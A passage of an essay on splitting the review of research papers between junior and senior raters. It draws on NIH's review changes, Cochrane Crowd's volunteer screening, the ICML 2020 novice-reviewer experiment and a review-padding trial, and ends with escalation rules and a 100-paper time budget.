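The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) changed how it reviews most research project grants for applications due on or after 25 January 2025. Under the *Simplified Peer Review Framework*, reviewers give one score from 1 to 9 for the importance of the research and another for its rigour and feasibility. They judge the applicants' expertise and resources only as sufficient or not, and must explain any gap. The NIH hopes this will reduce the influence of general scientific reputation.

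Reviewers then give an overall impact score for how likely the project is to have a sustained, powerful influence on its field. No formula connects this score to the other two, and an application doesn't have to be strong on everything, so reviewers can weigh importance against rigour as they like. The importance and rigour scores also overlap, since reviewers consider the rigour of earlier research when they score importance. And because the same people give both scores, their opinion on one can affect the other, as probably happened with ACL 2023's scores for soundness and excitement.

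A smaller change comes closer to dividing the work between people. Reviewers used to examine plans for sharing resources and two other administrative matters that had no effect on the overall score. NIH staff now examine them instead. This change takes some work away from experts without asking anyone less experienced to judge the science.

### Volunteers and experts at Cochrane Crowd

Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews the evidence on medical treatments, goes much further in dividing work. Its reviewers need to find every randomised controlled trial (an experiment that assigns patients to treatments by chance) of a treatment. Database searches return huge numbers of records, most of them irrelevant, so in 2016 it launched Cochrane Crowd, a website where anyone can help sort them.

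A volunteer reads the title and abstract of a study and chooses "RCT" (a randomised or nearly randomised trial), "Reject" or "Unsure". Noel-Storr (2019), in *Working with a new kind of team*, describes the rules:

1. Volunteers complete 20 practice records before they start.
2. A record is settled when four volunteers in a row independently give the same answer.
3. If one of them disagrees or chooses "Unsure", the record goes to a more experienced "resolver".
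4. Volunteers who have classified 1,000 records very accurately, with few "Unsure" answers, can become experts. Their answers carry more weight, so records need fewer of them.

Noel-Storr compared the crowd's decisions with those of experienced screeners on 6,041 records. The crowd missed 4 trials and wrongly accepted 58 other records, so it found 99.1% of the trials (its sensitivity) and rejected 99.0% of the other records (its specificity). These figures imply that the sample contained roughly 440 trials, so about 12% of the records the crowd accepted were not trials. This balance suits Cochrane, because a reviewer can discard a wrongly accepted record later but may never see a missed trial.

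About 15% of records needed a resolver. Noel-Storr, Dooley and colleagues (2021) later evaluated three such tasks in *An evaluation of Cochrane Crowd found that crowdsourcing produced accurate results*. In those tasks, 16.6% to 19.7% of records needed a resolver, and sensitivity was between 97.7% and 99.7%. The accuracy figures seem to include the records that resolvers settled, so they describe volunteers and resolvers together.

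A simple calculation gives similar numbers. If each volunteer is right 95% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the first four all give the right answer in

0.95⁴ = 0.81

of cases. They all give the same wrong answer in about six cases per million, and the other 19% go to a resolver. But the crowd actually missed about one trial in 110, so some abstracts must have misled most of the people who read them, or misled the resolver.

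Using a single volunteer would be much less safe. *Single-reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent of relevant studies* reports a randomised trial in which 280 participants on the same platform made nearly 25,000 decisions about 2,000 abstracts.

Accuracy also depends on the question. Kennett, Chiocchia and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive bias modification for social anxiety*, asked the crowd to find studies for a review of a computer-based psychological treatment. Volunteers had to consider the participants and the treatment as well as the type of study, and they had only five practice records. The 695 records they picked out of 10,198 included 109 of the 123 eligible studies (89%). Kennett and colleagues blame the missed studies on the harder question and the short training, and conclude that at least one member of the review team may still have to read every record. In that case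 the crowd would replace only the second reader.

Noel-Storr warns that the method works poorly for subjective questions, because there has to be a right and a wrong answer. Of the questions about the probe paper, the one most like the crowd's task is whether each of its forty references exists, rather than whether 500 answers are enough for its conclusion.

### Novice reviewers at ICML 2020

Cochrane's volunteers answer one narrow question. *A Novice-Reviewer Experiment to Address Scarcity of Qualified Reviewers in Large Conferences* (Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues, 2020) tested whether novices could write whole reviews at ICML 2020, a large machine learning conference.

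A research team recruited students and recent graduates, mostly from five leading American universities, and gave each of them one of 19 unpublished papers to review. The papers' authors, the team and an outside expert assessed the 134 reviews they received without seeing the scores the novices had given. The 52 novices whose reviews got excellent feedback from everyone who read them then joined the conference as reviewers. Only about 12% of them had the publications and reviewing experience that the conference required of people who volunteered in the usual way.

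A senior researcher answered the novices' questions during the conference, and the novices also received examples and extra reminders. The organisers asked them to correct common faults in their first drafts, such as writing about the authors instead of the paper. Mentoring all 52 novices took about half the work of one meta-reviewer, a senior person who oversees roughly 20 submissions.

The meta-reviewers rated reviews from 1 (failed to meet expectations) to 3 (exceeded them), without knowing who was in the experiment. The novices averaged 2.26 and the main pool 2.08. The invited reviewers, who were generally more senior, averaged 2.14 on the same papers as the novices, but the difference between the two groups was not quite statistically significant.

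The novices had several advantages. They reviewed three papers each, while other reviewers averaged 5.4, and their papers matched their interests better. They were also the best 52 of 134 novices, but were compared with the whole pool of ordinary reviewers. First-time reviewers may also try harder. Stelmakh and colleagues cite an analysis of another conference, NeurIPS 2020, in which people new to reviewing for large conferences got slightly higher ratings than experienced reviewers.

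The novices' reviews were also two-thirds longer, averaging 4,759 characters against 2,858. Stelmakh and colleagues warned that meta-reviewers might have judged quality by length. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2023) later reported a randomised trial at NeurIPS 2022 which confirmed that length alone can raise ratings. The researchers padded ten reviews from an average of 268 words to 755 by repeating headings, summaries and the papers' own abstracts. They then randomly gave 458 reviewers and meta-reviewers either the original or the padded version of one review. On a seven-point scale, the padded versions averaged 4.29 and the originals 3.73. The evaluators also thought that the padded reviews covered the papers better.

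Padding therefore raised ratings by about 9% of the width of the scale, the same as the novices' lead at ICML. The comparison is rough because padding nearly tripled the length of the reviews and had a smaller effect among meta-reviewers, the group that rated the novices. Some of the novices' extra text was presumably useful, but length could still account for a good part of their lead.

The ICML experiment is good evidence that selected and mentored novices can write reviews that senior people find at least as good as usual. We learn little from it about whether the novices were right, because nobody counted the errors they found or missed. A laboratory that promotes junior raters based on such ratings may mainly encourage them to write more. In Goldberg and colleagues' data, different evaluators also disagreed about which of two reviews was better roughly 30% of the time, compared with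 the 50% expected from guessing. Scoring the raters on papers with known faults avoids both problems.

Stelmakh and colleagues suggest that junior reviewers could examine technical details, such as proofs, while senior researchers concentrate on the broader picture and on subjective criteria such as impact. This is close to the split between junior and senior raters discussed here, but their experiment didn't test it, since every novice wrote a full review.

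### Which cases should go to a senior rater?

Escalation means passing a case from a junior to a senior rater under a stated rule. The rule can depend on disagreement between raters, a rater's low confidence, the stakes, or chance.

Escalating disagreements to a senior rater works well for checks. Suppose two students each answer the same 30 checks on each of 100 papers, are right 95% of the time and make independent mistakes. They will disagree on about 285 of the 3,000 checks, and the senior rater will see those. The senior rater won't see the seven or eight checks on which both students give the same wrong answer, and there will be more of these if the students use the same AI system.

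The rule works poorly for judgments of importance. The scientists who rated individual criticisms of papers agreed on their significance only about 60% of the time. At that rate, about 40% of cases would reach a senior rater after two other people had spent time on them, and the two raters' agreement on the other cases wouldn't be a good reason to trust those ratings. It makes more sense to give such questions to a senior rater from the start.

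Escalating cases of low confidence takes less rater time, because it needs only one junior rater. But raters may not know when a case is beyond their ability. The novices at ICML rated their own expertise lower than other reviewers did (2.83 against 2.98 on a four-point scale) but were about as confident in their reviews (3.05 against 3.03). Their papers were better matched to them, which may have justified some of that confidence. In the reproduction tests, AI agents' confidence was no more reliable as a guide.

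A rater's confidence is more useful once someone has compared it with results. *Machine learning for identifying Randomized Controlled Trials* describes one of Cochrane's systems, in which a program first estimates the probability that a record reports a randomised trial. The system discards records below 10% and passes the rest to the crowd, except those the database has already labelled as trials. A laboratory could set a similar threshold for each student by asking how confident they are in each answer, as a percentage, and including some questions with known answers. If a student who reports 90% confidence is right only 70% of the time, a senior rater should see those answers too.

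Escalation by stakes does not depend on what the junior raters think. PLOS ONE invites a statistical reviewer for every clinical trial, whether or not anyone has noticed a problem. Anybody can recognise a clinical trial, so the rule takes no expertise to apply. A laboratory could similarly require a full senior review of any paper it plans to cite in deciding whether to release a model. The stakes can change after the first evaluation. The probe paper may seem low-stakes until somebody wants to use the probe to monitor a deployed model, and the paper should then go back to a senior rater.

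All three rules can miss a paper that the students passed confidently, agreed about and didn't think important. A random audit, in which a senior rater fully reviews a few papers chosen at random, can still catch such a paper, but a clean audit of one small batch is weak reassurance. If 10 papers out of 100 contain a serious fault that everyone has missed, auditing 10 at random has a 67% chance of including at least one of them. If 5 papers have such a fault, the chance is 42%. Clean audits of three such batches would be much stronger evidence, because an auditor who recognises the faults would have only about a 4% chance of finding none if each batch contained 10 faulty papers.

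### A budget for 100 papers

As an illustration, suppose a full senior review takes six hours, so reviewing 100 papers takes 600. If junior raters share the work, senior raters might spend 100 hours writing checks, 30 resolving disputes, 80 judging importance and 60 auditing ten papers in full. That totals 270 hours, a saving of 330, or 55%.

Writing the checks is the most important use of senior time. The 100 hours allow one hour per paper, which is realistic only if most of the checks can be reused across papers. Each of PaperBench's rubrics took weeks to write. The table shows what happens if each rubric takes one 40-hour week.

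| Senior hours for 100 papers | One hour of writing per paper | Ten shared rubrics, a week each | A rubric for every paper, a week each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing checks | 100 | 400 | 4,000 |
| Resolving disputes | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Judging importance | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Auditing | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Total | 270 | 570 | 4,170 |

With a new rubric for every paper, the split takes about seven times as long as having senior raters review everything. The other three tasks take 170 hours, so the split saves time only if writing the rubrics takes less than 430 hours, or 4.3 hours per paper. At a week per rubric, that is enough time to write ten rubrics for the 100 papers. A laboratory whose agents wrote all 100 papers on three research questions would need 120 hours to write one rubric per question, and 290 hours in total. If every paper addressed a different question, the laboratory would have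 to rely on general checks of code, data and citations.

Thirty hours is a tight allowance for disputes. If two students answer 30 checks per paper and disagree on 285 in total, as in the earlier example, it leaves about six minutes per dispute. That may be enough if both students have copied the relevant passage or line of code beside their answers. If they disagree on a fifth of the checks, the 600 disputes would take 63 hours at the same speed. If students often disagree on one check, it should usually be rewritten, because a clearer instruction can prevent the same dispute in the next batch.

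Forty-eight minutes per paper may also be too little time to judge importance, since a senior rater has to understand the paper first. At two hours per paper, this task takes 200 hours and the total rises to 390, which still saves 210. Cutting the audit when time runs short would be a mistake, because it is the only task that tests whether the students' agreed answers are right. It is also the easiest task to cut, because nothing visibly goes wrong without it.

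The budget leaves out recruiting and supervising the students. At ICML, selecting the novices took one organiser two to four days and the conference's chairs a few hours, and mentoring them took additional time. If the same students stay for several batches, this adds little to each batch.

Junior raters spend more time than senior raters. The Cornell lab's figures suggest that a student needs roughly 15 to 20 hours to check a paper's code and data. At that rate, 100 papers would take 1,500 to 2,000 hours before anyone gives a second opinion. The split saves senior time but uses more human time overall, unless AI agents do most of the reruns.

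If students do the checks first, senior raters have fewer papers to read, but students may spend 15 hours on a paper that a senior rater would have dismissed from its abstract. A senior rater could look at each of the 100 papers for ten minutes before the checks begin, which takes 17 hours. If 30 papers clearly aren't worth pursuing, this saves the students 450 to 600 hours. Because senior raters disagree so much about importance, they should use this first look only to remove papers that nobody is likely to defend, and the random audit should include a few of the removed papers.
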